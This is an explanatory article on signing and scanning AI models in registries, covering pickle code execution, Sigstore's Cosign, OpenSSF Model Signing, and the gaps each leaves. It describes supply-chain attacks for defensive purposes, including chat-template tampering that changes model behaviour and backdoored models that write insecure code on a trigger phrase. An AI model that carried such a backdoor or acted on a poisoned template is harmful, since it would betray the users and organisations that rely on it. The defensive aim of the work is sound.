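# Signing and Scanning AI Models in Registries: Sigstore, ModelScan and Their Limits

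## What a model registry stores, and what signing and scanning check

A model registry is a service that stores and distributes trained AI models. Training a large model takes more computing power than most organisations have, so developers commonly download one that someone else has trained and use it as it is or adapt it. The largest registry, Hugging Face, hosted more than 1.8 million models in 2025, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, also lists Kaggle, ModelScope and the ONNX Model Zoo. The chip maker NVIDIA runs a registry called NGC, and many companies keep their models in private registries.

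Some model files can run code on the computer that opens them, so downloading a model from a stranger is risky. Two common defences are signing and scanning. A publisher can sign a model so that users can check who released the files and whether anyone has changed them since. A registry or a user can scan the model with a static scanner, a program that inspects a file for dangerous instructions without loading it. How much either defence protects users depends first on what the download contains.

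### What a user downloads

Most of a model download is weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A configuration file specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and which software can run it. Language models also need a tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces and gives each piece a number. Models for conversation come with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. If the standard software libraries have no code for a model's design, the publisher may add Python files, which the user's computer has to run before it can use the weights.

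The smaller parts of a model deserve as much attention as the weights, because a few altered lines in a chat template can change the model's behaviour while every weight stays the same. *Trust at Inference Time*, a study by the data and security company Splunk, describes the template as a "persistent policy layer" that executes whenever the model runs, whether or not the user knows it is there. The study covers GGUF, the single-file format that most programs for running language models on personal computers use, which stores the template inside the model file. Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models in January 2026.

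These parts reach the user in one of two forms. On Hugging Face, a model is a repository, which is a folder of files with a history of changes, much like a software project. The other form is a container image, which is kept in a container registry. An image is a package of files and settings from which a computer starts a program in isolation. The registry stores the image as a stack of layers, listed in a manifest. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) sets the standards for images and manifests, so a company that packages its models this way can keep them in the same place, and under the same controls, as its other software.

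### Serialization, and why opening a file can run code

A program that is using a model holds it in memory as a web of linked objects. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) defines serialization as converting such objects into a form that a program can write to a file, and deserialization as rebuilding them from the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides serialization formats into data-based formats, such as GGUF and safetensors, which store values according to a fixed scheme, and code-based formats, which store instructions for rebuilding the objects.

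Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, is code-based. It became popular because it can store almost any Python object. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, saves files with pickle by default. A PyTorch file can contain a model's architecture and training state as well as its weights. Safetensors stores only arrays of numbers and their descriptions.

A pickle file is a short program for a very simple virtual machine built into Python. Comments in Python's source code, in the copy hosted by the Android Open Source Project, explain how the machine works. It has no loops or conditionals and runs each instruction once, in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, and most instructions add a value to the top or remove one from it. The value on top at the end is the loaded object.

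Take a pickle file whose only effect is to print the word "hello". It needs six instructions:

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the names `builtins` and `print` | Finds the function `print` in Python's module `builtins` and puts it on the stack | `print` |
| MARK | Puts down a marker | `print`, marker |
| UNICODE, with the text `hello` | Puts the text on the stack | `print`, marker, `"hello"` |
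| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one list of arguments | `print`, `("hello",)` |
| REDUCE | Takes the function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back | `None` |
| STOP | Ends the process and hands over the top of the stack | empty |

The word appears on the screen at the fifth step, before the program that opened the file has received an object it could examine and reject. GLOBAL can also fetch functions that delete files or pass commands to the operating system, and REDUCE will call them.

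A pickle file can refer to functions only by name and cannot define new ones, so an attacker can use only functions already on the victim's computer. This restriction gives little protection because, as Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* explains, some of Python's standard functions run code supplied as a string. The page demonstrates this by inserting a harmless message into an ordinary pickle file. When the file is loaded, the message appears and then the original data loads as usual. A user who opened a malicious model made this way would get a working model and might notice nothing.

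Forbidding GLOBAL and REDUCE altogether would also block legitimate models that need them. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library whose arrays name a function that reads the weights back from disk. The pickle file records that function, and the machine calls it on loading. A malicious file can contain the same instructions in the same order, with a different function name. Python's developers gave up on telling the two apart. Up to version 2.2, the machine checked whether someone had marked a function as safe for loading. Version 2.3 dropped the check along with, in the words of the source comments, "any pretense" that pickles from untrusted parties might be safe. The current documentation of Python's *pickle* module warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

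### How common pickle files still are

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 (9.3%) of these repositories. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of the models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, using nearly the same threshold for popularity. They counted repositories of every age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones, so the difference between 45% and the later 9% can't be read as a decline over time. New publishers may well be moving to safer formats, but old models stay online and people still download them. In the 2025 study, repositories with at least one pickle file accounted for over 2.1 billion downloads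 a month. Most of those downloads went to repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, but more than 400 million a month went to repositories that offered only pickle.

### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file, computed with a hash function such as SHA-256. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. Even a tiny change to the file produces an unrelated digest. For example, the SHA-256 digest of `hello` begins with `2cf24dba`, while that of `Hello`, which differs in one byte, begins with `185f8db3`. The same is true of a model file of many gigabytes, so a user who knows the right digest can detect a change to one weight among billions.

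The user needs to know the correct digest. If the registry displays it next to the file, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the digest too. A signature solves this problem because making one requires a private key that the registry does not hold. The publisher calculates the file's digest and signs it with that key. The user calculates the digest of the downloaded file and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if the file has changed or if someone else's key made the signature.

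To rely on a signature, the user must still know which key belongs to which publisher. Sigstore, the open-source system that most recent work on signing models builds on, ties each signature to a login identity and records it in a public log.

A signature covers only the bytes that were signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the files around the model. It reports that publishers commonly sign the weights or the container image but not the templates and configuration files, so someone can rewrite the template while the signature on the weights remains valid. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent that attack completely, but according to the paper, this is rarely done on open model hubs, partly because developers treat templates as freely editable.

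### Five threats

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that open models have a supply chain just as software does, with significant risks that attackers have already begun to exploit. Their conference slides, *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, adapt a standard diagram that marks eight points at which an attacker can interfere with a software package, from the source code to the moment of use. In the version for models, training replaces building, and the model hub replaces the package registry. Machine learning researchers had already studied attacks through training data extensively, but *Position* argues that the rest of the chain is exposed as well. The diagram helps users distinguish between dangers that are often all called "malicious", five of which matter for signing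 and scanning.

The simplest threat is that someone alters a file after its release, by breaking into the registry or intercepting the download. A signature can reveal any such change if it covers the file and the user verifies it, while a scan can reveal the change only if the change added suspicious code. Signing exists to counter this threat, which is why Meiklejohn and colleagues propose it as a first step.

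Attackers can spread malware through a model registry without breaking into anything. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository included a Python file that fetched and ran software for stealing information from Windows computers. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports suspicions that the attackers had inflated the figures. An impostor can also sign files, so users can detect the fraud from a signature only if they know which identity to expect and check for it. A scan can detect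 it if the scanner recognises the harmful code, but here the code was in a separate Python file, which a scanner that reads only pickle files would have missed.

A third danger is that an attacker may take control of the publisher's build system, before the model reaches the registry. Large publishers usually rely on an automated system that collects the code and its dependencies, packages the model and often signs the result. An attacker who controls this system can insert harmful code before the signing step. The signature will still be valid and identify the right publisher, so checking it won't reveal the attack. A scan can detect the inserted code only if it resembles something the scanner already recognizes. Some publishers add an attestation, a signed statement about how a file was made, such as which build system produced it. Checking the attestation can expose a file that came from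 the wrong system, but it can't show that an attacker controlled the right one.

Scanners look for code hidden in a model file or placed beside it. A scan can in principle reveal such code, because the instructions have to be present in the file for the victim's computer to carry them out. A signature shows only who vouched for the file, including any code in it. Hugging Face likewise says that signed uploads guarantee where a file came from, not that it is safe. Scanning is harder in practice because, as Qin and colleagues explain, a model file is often an archive with pickle data somewhere inside, and the scanner has to find the same data that the loading program will find. Scanners also have to cover formats other than pickle. Casey and colleagues show that files for the Keras library can hold a layer that wraps an arbitrary function. They class the ONNX format as unsafe too, but on weaker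 grounds. Their attack puts a command in the file's descriptive data, where it does nothing until a separate script beside the model reads it out and runs it, so the script is what needs inspecting.

The last threat involves no code. A publisher, or someone who tampers with the training data, can make a model behave normally except in chosen circumstances. For instance, it might write insecure software whenever a certain phrase appears. Neither a signature nor a scan for dangerous instructions can reveal this, since the file is exactly what the publisher released and contains only numbers. As a partial remedy, Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that a given item was or was not in the training data. Such a proof could show that a model was trained on a dataset already known to be poisoned, but someone would still have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

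## Cosign: signing a container image that carries a model

A company that keeps its models in a container registry can sign them with Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool. Developers built Cosign for ordinary software, but it works the same way on an image that contains a model because it signs the image's digest without examining the layers' contents.

### How models get into a container registry

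The simplest method is to copy the weights into an image as one more layer, next to the program that runs the model. The program and the weights then share one manifest and one digest, so one signature covers both. But large models make images of many gigabytes, and a team that updates the program has to release the whole package again under a new digest.

A company can also store the model as a separate OCI artifact, which has a manifest and layers like an image but contains no program to start. KitOps, an open-source packaging tool, puts weights, datasets, code and documentation in separate layers, so a user can download only the weights. ModelPack, a specification for such packages hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), defines standard labels for the layers so that different tools can read the same package. Cosign can sign such an artifact the same way it signs an image,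 but the model and the program that runs it then have separate digests, so users need to check two signatures.

### Signing with a key that lasts for minutes

In traditional signing, a publisher has to protect one private key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign as the publisher until somebody notices. Sigstore's "keyless" signing still uses a key, but Cosign makes a new one for each signature and keeps it only in memory. Suppose Alice releases models for a company and wants to sign an image.

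1. Alice logs in to an account with an identity provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The provider returns a token, which is a short signed statement of who she is. The protocol for this exchange is OpenID Connect (OIDC), which many websites also use for their "Sign in with Google" buttons.
2. Cosign generates a private key and a matching public key. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with proof that it holds the private key.
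3. Fulcio checks the token against the identity provider's own keys. It then issues a certificate that links the new public key to Alice's email address and names the provider that vouched for her. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
4. Cosign uses the private key to sign a short statement that contains the digest of the image's manifest.
5. Cosign sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns signed evidence that it has done so.
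6. Cosign packs the signature, the certificate and the evidence from the log into one file, a bundle, and uploads it to the registry.

Fulcio also writes every certificate to a second public log. As Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* explains, that log holds only certificates, while Rekor holds signatures and attestations. Alice can watch both logs for entries she did not make.

The certificate expires long before most people download the image, but the signature stays usable for years because the certificate only has to be valid at the moment of signing, which a signed timestamp can prove. If someone recovered Alice's private key the next day, it would be useless to them, since any new signature would have a timestamp outside the certificate's 10-minute validity period.

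Automated build systems can also log in, and the certificate then names a workflow, the script that the system ran, instead of a person. Chainguard, a company that sells hardened container images, tells its customers to expect an identity made up of a GitHub repository, one release script in it and the main branch. A signature from any other script, even one in the same repository, fails the check.

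Storing the signature doesn't alter the image. According to Sigstore's *Cosign Bundle Specification*, Cosign uploads the bundle, then a small manifest that points to it and contains the image's digest in a field named `subject`. Registries that follow version 1.1 of the OCI standard index these references, so a user can look up all the signatures and attestations attached to an image. Anyone who can write to the repository can attach a bundle to any image there, so a bundle can't be trusted until Cosign has checked its contents.

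### Why the verifier has to name the signer

Bob, who wants to run Alice's image, first needs genuine public keys for Fulcio and the two logs. Cosign fetches them through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software updates securely. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions control the root of this chain of trust. Cosign then checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names the expected person and provider, that the signature matches the key in the certificate, and that Alice signed while the certificate was valid. It also compares the digest in the signed statement with the image's digest.

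Bob has to supply the expected identity and issuer (the identity provider) himself. Fulcio gives a certificate to anyone who can log in, so an attacker with a free email account can produce a technically valid signature. Only the identity in the certificate distinguishes it from Alice's. Bob has to check the issuer too, because a careless or compromised provider could authenticate someone else as the owner of Alice's email address.

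According to Sigstore's manual page for *cosign verify*, keyless verification requires both an identity and an issuer. Cosign also accepts patterns in place of exact values, so users can defeat the requirement. An example in a 2024 copy of Sigstore's documentation uses a pattern that matches every identity and issuer. Anyone who used that command in production would check only that someone had signed the image.

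Bob also needs a trustworthy way to learn Alice's identity. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* recommends that projects publish the signer's identity in a place that only trusted people can edit. Its example is the Python Software Foundation, which lists the email address and issuer for each signed release of Python. If Bob reads the identity on the model's registry page, an attacker who controls that page can replace the model, the signature and the identity together.

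### One changed byte

Suppose Alice's image has three layers: an operating system, a program that serves the model, and the weights. An attacker with write access to the registry wants to change one byte of the weights. The digests below are invented and shortened.

| Object | Digest when Alice signed | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with the weights | `a41c` | `7be0` |
| Manifest, which lists the layers' digests | `c92f` | `15d8` |
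| Manifest digest in Alice's signed statement | `c92f` | `c92f` |

If the attacker changes only the stored layer, the attack fails even without Cosign. Bob's container software computes the digest of the downloaded layer, gets `7be0` instead of the `a41c` listed in the manifest, and rejects the download.

So the attacker has to write a new manifest that lists `7be0`. Because the text has changed, the manifest's own digest changes from `c92f` to `15d8`. The attacker then moves the image's tag, the readable label such as `v2` that people use to request it, to the new manifest. The altered image's digests are now consistent with one another, so a user who downloads `v2` without checking a signature gets the altered weights and no warning.

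When Bob runs Cosign, it resolves `v2` to the digest `15d8` and queries the registry for signatures that refer to it. There are none, so verification fails. The attacker can try to get around this by copying Alice's bundle and setting its `subject` field to `15d8`. Cosign will then find a bundle with a genuine signature from Alice, but the statement she signed contains `c92f`. As Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* notes, Cosign compares the two digests by default, and the mismatch makes verification fail. An option for unusual signature formats turns off this comparison and the protection it provides. Editing the digest inside the statement would invalidate the signature. The attacker's remaining option is to sign the new manifest from another account, but then the certificate will contain the wrong name.

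Write access to the registry is therefore not enough for an attacker to pass off altered weights as Alice's. The attacker would also need access to her account, control of part of Sigstore, or a victim who does not verify properly.

### Refusing unsigned images automatically

Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises containers across a group of machines. They can configure it to run only containers whose image signatures have been verified. Every request to run a container goes to a central server, which can send the request to a program called an admission controller before accepting it. The documentation of SecureScan, a small open-source project, lists Sigstore's Policy Controller and Kyverno as controllers that can check signatures.

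An administrator writes a rule with two main parts. *Sigstore and Cosign*, by the software testing company HelpMeTest, gives an example in which one part is a pattern that selects all images from a company's own section of a registry, and the other specifies Fulcio as the certificate authority and lists the acceptable identities. When somebody asks Kubernetes to run a matching image, the controller looks for a signature and performs the same checks as Cosign. If the checks fail, Kubernetes refuses the request.

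The rule applies only where the administrator has switched it on and only to images that match the pattern. It can miss models stored as separate artifacts. If a program inside the container downloads the model after starting, the admission controller does not check the download. Recent versions of Kubernetes can also attach an artifact from a registry to a container as a folder, and a rule that inspects only the container's own image would not check that artifact.

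### Cosign 3 and Rekor 2

Sigstore announced Cosign 3 on 7 October 2025 in *Cosign v3 is now available* (2025). Sigstore explains that its libraries for other programming languages had gained features that Cosign lacked, and that adding them required changes incompatible with older versions. Cosign 3 turns these features on by default. The main one is the bundle, which contains everything needed to verify a signature without contacting the log. Users can still go back to the old format, but Sigstore plans to remove it in Cosign 4.

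The new version also changes where Cosign stores signatures. It used to save each one under a tag next to the image, named using the image's digest, but now uses the `subject` field and the registry's index. Tools that look for the old tag can't find the new signatures. *OCI Storage Encoding Format*, from the documentation for the open-source build system Tekton, warns that one older type of Kyverno rule has this problem and that its users must switch to a newer type. Otherwise, the rule would reject correctly signed images.

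Sources differ on how to handle registries that do not support version 1.1 of the OCI standard. Sigstore's *OCI and Referrers* advises users to return to the old format. Tekton instead relies on a fallback in which the software maintains the list of references itself, under a tag. The fallback works, but if two programs update the list at the same time, one entry can be lost.

An image can have several bundles, such as a signature and an attestation, stored in the same format. Tekton's documentation also warns that when Cosign checks them with a fixed public key, it reports success if any one is valid. A script that looks only for success could accept an image with a valid attestation and a broken signature, so it should also check which kind of bundle passed.

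Sigstore rebuilt its transparency log in the same period. Rekor 2 stores its entries in fixed blocks called tiles, which ordinary web caches can serve, making the log cheaper to run. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* lists several other changes, including a new source for the timestamps that show when a signature entered the log. Rekor 1 supplied these timestamps itself. Sigstore had identified this as a weakness in its threat model, because an attacker who took over the Rekor server could alter the times and make signatures from expired certificates look valid. Rekor 2 relies on a separate timestamp service, so an attacker who controls only the log can no longer backdate a signature. Cosign has required a timestamp from such a service for Rekor 2 entries since version 3.0.5, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github sigstore/cosign v3.0.5*.

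Rekor 2 also has no search index, so a publisher can't look up an email address in the log and has to run a monitoring program that reads entries as they arrive. Sigstore plans to offer a new index whose answers users can verify. It also plans to add witnesses, outside parties that confirm that entries have only been added to the log, never changed or removed. At launch, the project kept Rekor 1 as the default for new signatures to give people time to upgrade. Older verification software can't read Rekor 2 entries, so a company has to update the systems that check signatures before the ones that make them.

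### Flaws in Cosign's own checks

All of this depends on Cosign performing its checks correctly. The stack.watch page *Sigstore Cosign*, which collects vulnerability reports, lists none for 2025, but at least four became public in 2026.

Cosign is supposed to confirm that the Rekor log entry in a bundle belongs to the artifact being verified. NIST's *CVE-2026-22703 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw disclosed in January that let an attacker make Cosign accept an entry for something unrelated. The attacker needed a stolen identity or key, but could then sign malware that passed verification and leave no record for the real owner to find, which defeats the purpose of a public log. According to GitLab's advisory database, Cosign 2 was vulnerable by default, but Cosign 3 was not. Sigstore had fixed the same problem before, but a later reorganisation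 of the code brought it back. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 contain the new fix.

The most serious of the four flaws affected files checked outside a registry, which could include a single file of model weights. Docker's *GHSA-fx35-mq7g-6g98* explains that if Cosign could not read the certificate in an old-format bundle, it silently fell back to a simpler check that ignored the expected identity and issuer. An attacker could therefore sign a file with any key and have it accepted as the publisher's, and Cosign would print "Verified OK". The flaw did not affect container images or the new bundle format. Sigstore fixed it in versions 3.1.3 and 2.6.5, and Arch Linux had packaged version 3.1.3 by 7 September (*cosign 3.1.3-1*, 2026).

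The other two flaws had a narrower reach. OSV's *GHSA-w6c6-c85g-mmv6* (2026), published in April, describes a flaw that made Cosign accept some attestations of the wrong type when checking files. The Nixpkgs security tracker describes an error in how Cosign handled the validity periods of certificate authorities. This error could affect companies that run their own certificate authorities, but not users of the public Sigstore service.

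### What a valid image signature leaves open

Even when Cosign works perfectly, a valid signature may not cover the model's weights. Many images contain only the program that runs the model and the name of a repository on Hugging Face or another hub. The program downloads the weights when the container starts. If someone replaces the weights on the hub, the image doesn't change, so Alice's signature remains valid. Developers can avoid this by putting the weights in the image, or by storing their digest there and having the program check the download against it before loading anything.

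An attacker can move a tag to a different image after Bob has verified it. If Bob verifies the image under the tag `v2` and downloads `v2` a minute later, he may run an image he never checked. SecureScan's documentation recommends referring to images by digest in production. Bob should look up the digest once, then use it both to verify the image and to run it. Admission controllers can do this for him by replacing the tag in a request with the digest they have checked.

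An attacker can also use Alice's own signatures against her customers. Suppose she signed version 1 in March, discovered a security hole in it, and signed version 2 in June. Someone with write access to the registry can point the `latest` tag back at version 1. Cosign will approve it because Alice signed that image while her certificate was valid. The certificate's short life doesn't prevent this, since it limits when Alice can sign, not how long her signature stays valid.

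Software update systems deal with this by distributing signed lists of current versions, and the lists expire after a set time. TUF works this way, and *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes its purpose as ensuring that downloads are authentic and current. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own keys, but a Cosign signature does not give users' images the same protection. A small company can block a list of withdrawn digests or allow only digests it has approved. McCann also points out that a Sigstore signature does not show which registry delivered an artifact. A company that assumes everything in its private registry has passed an internal review cannot tell from the signature that a particular copy came from a public registry.

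Stolen accounts are a bigger problem. If an attacker logs in as Alice, Fulcio will issue a certificate in her name and the signature will pass every check. Sigstore can't prevent this, but the theft leaves a trace in the public logs that somebody has to look for. Fulcio does not monitor its certificate log for misuse, and according to Sigstore's documentation, misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services might also go undetected if no third party watches. The project offers a free monitoring program and advises publishers to protect their accounts with two-factor authentication. Monitoring can only alert Alice after the attacker has signed something, and by then Bob may have installed it.

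Finally, the image may have contained a malicious file when Alice signed it. She might have downloaded a pickle model from a hub, copied it into the image without inspecting it and signed the result. Attackers can also get a legitimate build system to sign malware, as happened in the TanStack attack of May 2026. As a partial defence, a company's admission rule can require a signed attestation that a scanner has examined the image. The rule would still admit any malicious file the scanner missed.

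## OpenSSF Model Signing on NVIDIA NGC and Kaggle

Cosign signs the digest of a container image's manifest, but a model on Hugging Face or Kaggle is a folder of files and has no such manifest. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for signing all the files in a model's folder together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes the standard, and the Sigstore project maintains a free tool for it, model-signing. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes on NGC this way, and Kaggle has experimented with signing models automatically as users upload them.

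### Why one signature should cover the whole folder

A large model usually comes in many files, partly because registries limit the size of each one. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 GB and accepts none over 50 GB. The model works as intended only if the weights and the smaller files that accompany them belong to the same release.

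If Alice signed each file separately, an attacker could mix files from different releases without invalidating any signature. Suppose her second release corrects a mistake in the first one's chat template. The attacker could put the old template next to the new weights. Bob would find Alice's genuine signature on every file and couldn't tell that she had never released that combination.

She could instead pack everything into one archive and sign that. Red Hat objects that even a small correction, such as changing one line in the configuration, would require signing and distributing the whole archive again. Bob would also have to download the whole archive to verify any file in it. Some repositories offer the same weights in several formats, so he might have to download an unwanted pickle copy just to verify the safetensors copy.

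OMS avoids both problems by signing a list of the files' digests. Alice still needs a new signature when she changes one file, but the other files and their digests stay the same. The list also lets users check only the files they need, as *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) points out. That paper comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that publishes security guidance.

### What the signature file contains

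The tool writes the signature to a separate file, called `model.sig` by default, and leaves the model's own files unchanged. The signature file has four layers, from the inside out:

1. The manifest lists the path and digest of every file in the model.
2. An in-toto statement wraps the list. In-toto is an open standard for statements about software, and each statement has a label for the kind of claim it makes. Here the label marks the list as a model signature.
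3. A signing envelope holds the statement together with the signature over it, so that users don't have to keep track of two files. The format is called DSSE, for Dead Simple Signing Envelope.
4. A Sigstore bundle adds what a user needs to check the signature. If Alice signed with her Sigstore login, this is her certificate from Fulcio and the evidence from the Rekor log. Otherwise it is a public key or a chain of certificates.

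The digests use SHA-256 unless Alice chooses another hash function. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* explains that the tool can also split large files into 1 GB pieces and list a digest for each. Several processor cores can then hash one file at the same time, but the signature file becomes longer.

### Missing, changed and extra files

Bob gives the tool the folder, the signature file, and the identity and provider he expects. The tool checks the signature and the signer's identity, much as Cosign does. It then computes the digests of the files in his folder and compares them with Alice's list. In this example the digests are invented and shortened, and three things have gone wrong:

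| File | Digest in Alice's signed list | Digest in Bob's folder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | `91ac` | `91ac` | Match |
| `tokenizer.json` | `3d07` | No such file | Missing |
| `weights-1.safetensors` | `e5b2` | `f810` | Changed |
| `weights-2.safetensors` | `08f4` | `08f4` | Match |
| `chat_template.jinja` | Not listed | `c66e` | Extra |

Any one of these faults makes verification fail. Red Hat demonstrated the first by signing one of IBM's Granite models and then deleting its configuration file, after which the tool reported a mismatch. Catching an extra file is just as important, because some loading programs automatically use a template file if they find one in the folder. An attacker would only have to add one.

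The tool detects extra files only in the paths it checks. By default it skips files used by the version-control system Git, and a publisher can exclude other paths, such as the README file or a folder and everything inside it. A developer who builds the library into another program can also give it a fixed list of files to hash. If that list contains only the signed files, the program won't detect added files. The tool rejects symbolic links, which are pointers to files stored elsewhere, unless the user allows them.

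### How long hashing takes

CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory, since someone could change the files in between. Verification takes time because the tool has to read every byte to compute the files' digests. Checking the signature adds little to that time, since it covers only a short list of those digests.

According to *Sentry*, hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. Models have since grown much larger. NVIDIA's copy of Llama 3.1 on NGC is 131 GB and would take six to seven minutes to hash at the same rate. A company could tolerate that delay once after a download, but not many times a day as it starts new copies of the model.

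The researchers moved the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. Their system splits the weights into small blocks, hashes thousands of them at once and combines the results into one digest. With the hash function SHA-3, the best version was 269 times as fast as a CPU. With SHA-256, OMS's default, the largest speedup was about 52 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. The comparison was with sequential hashing, so the advantage over OMS's parallel options would probably be smaller.

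The GPU can hash a model only after the program has loaded it, and by then a malicious pickle file would already have run its code. The method can detect altered weights, but the configuration and chat template still need a separate check.

### Keys and versions

OMS does not require a Sigstore login. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists several ways to sign, which differ in what the user needs for verification:

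| How the publisher signs | What the user must supply | Entry in Sigstore's public log |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore login | The publisher's identity and identity provider | Yes |
| Private key | The matching public key | No |
| Certificate, self-signed or from a certificate authority | A certificate the user already trusts | No |
| Key in a hardware device | The public key, exported from the device | No |

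Companies can run a private copy of Sigstore with its own log. Keys in hardware devices must use the NIST P-256, P-384 or P-521 elliptic curve.

Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, explained this range in an OpenSSF podcast in July 2026. The group recommends Sigstore because publishers then have no long-lived key to protect, but many companies already have a traditional signing system and don't want to replace it just to sign models.

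Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the tool in April 2025. The developers had tried several layouts for the signature file before settling on one, and Maruseac recalled that some early adopters were already using a layout the developers dropped. In June 2025 Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented the format as a standard separate from the tool. The tool is written in Python, but the specification lets developers write compatible tools in other languages, such as Go or Rust. Version 1.1 followed in October 2025 and added support for hardware keys. In July 2026 Maruseac said version 1.2 would come soon.

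### Version 2 and the deleted line

Each signature file can currently hold only one statement. Publishers may want to add others, such as a signed test score or a statement that one model is a quantized copy of another. Maruseac warned that a model with a long history could end up with a few files of weights and tens of files of attestations. Version 2 is meant to put all the attestations in one file.

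The group's initial proposal is a text file with one signed attestation per line. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, written by the contributor ralphbean in December 2025, describes how such a file could grow. The producer signs the model and adds a record of how it was built. A public registry adds its own signature. A company that downloads the model adds the results of its security checks and, later, its quality tests. Before the model runs, an admission controller checks that the company's security and quality teams have both approved it.

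Maruseac objected to this design because somebody could delete a line. Each line has its own signature, so nobody can alter one unnoticed, but no signature covers the whole file. The model's signature could also cover the file, but then every new attestation would invalidate that signature. For this reason ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, opposes including the attestations in what the model's signature covers. Users would instead decide in advance which attestations they require and from whom, and their software would refuse a model that lacked any of them.

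Such a rule works for good news that Bob expects, such as a clean scan report, but not for warnings. If a security team adds a warning that the model has a backdoor, an attacker can delete it and the file will still meet Bob's requirements. He would need to get warnings from somewhere else, such as a list of withdrawn models. A missing attestation doesn't prove an attack either, because the proposal lets companies drop attestations they don't need. In July 2026 the group had still not agreed on a format.

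### Signing before publication

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. *Sentry* cites the case of an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

CoSAI describes three levels of protection. At the basic level, a publisher signs the finished model. At the next level, the publisher links that signature to the models and datasets that went into the finished model. At the most advanced level, signed records describe how the publisher made and tested the model, and a company's software can check those records against the company's rules. One rule might ban pickle files, which a signature alone would not do.

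*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that signs records of how a model was made, not just the finished files. It runs data preparation and training inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. Software in that environment computes a digest of everything that enters or leaves each step and signs the record with a key created there. Each record also includes the digests of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a model back to its training data.

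Unlike an OMS signature, Atlas could expose a cloud company that secretly trained a customer's model on altered data. With OMS alone, the customer would sign the finished model without knowing the data had been altered. The researchers tested Atlas by fine-tuning two existing language models and found that it added less than 8% overhead to training, though they describe these measurements as preliminary. They also note that GPUs, which do most of the computation in training large models, did not yet fully support this kind of protection.

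### How NVIDIA and Kaggle sign models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes on NGC. It signs each version with its own private key just before publication. A "Signed" badge appears on the model's page, and NVIDIA's command-line tool shows which models have a signed version. To check a model, a user downloads it along with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the model-signing tool.

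NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from the same service that supplies the models, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the certificate too. Users are safer if they download it once and keep it. NVIDIA's method also does not require an entry in a public log, where others could spot a forged signature.

The signature identifies NVIDIA even when another company made the model. Meta made Llama 3.1, for example, but the badge on its NGC page means that NVIDIA vouches for that copy. A user who wants proof that the files match Meta's original release would need a signature from Meta.

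Kaggle, which Google owns, tested a different approach. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs models in the background when users upload them as usual. Kaggle confirms which account is uploading, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account, and Kaggle stores the signature next to the model. The registry then verifies the signature and displays the result. Users can repeat the check in a Kaggle notebook or with the model-signing tool. In the July 2026 podcast, Maruseac described this as something Kaggle's software already does, though he also said that the group had "been working with Kaggle" to add signatures.

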